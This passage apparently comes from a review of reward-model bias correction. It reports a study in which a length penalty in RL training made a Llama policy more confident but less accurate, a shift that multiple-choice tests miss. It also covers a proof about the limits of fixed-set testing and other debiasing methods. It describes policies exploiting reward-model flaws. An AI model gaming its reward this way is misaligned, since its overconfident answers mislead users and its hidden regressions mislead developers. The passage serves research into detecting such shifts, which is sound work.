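A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted points for length. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
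| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

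Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlated features. Hedging takes up words, and the reward model already penalizes it, so dropping it is an easy way to shorten answers. That explains the rise in confidence better than the 15-point loss in accuracy. Shorter responses may also leave the model less room to work out the answer, in which case the penalty would reduce accuracy directly rather than by shifting the model to another bias. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

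Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out such a shift, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. In the proof, only the starting policy changes. The reward model, the correction and the test responses stay the same, so the test results are identical, but one policy improves while another picks up a new bias and gets worse. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This test still covers only the features that someone decides to measure. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had gone rather than moved.

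Direction removal and He and colleagues' retraining also depend on someone finding the bias first, and knowing about it may not be enough. Triple spaces, for example, raise scores on some topics and lower them on others. These opposite effects would largely cancel out in a direction averaged over all topics, so a developer would probably need a separate correction for each topic. Paraphrase training, Crome and the Bayesian model don't need a list of biases, but much of the problem remains. After paraphrase training, rewriting still caused a drop of 8 points on ordinary chat and almost 16 on reasoning.
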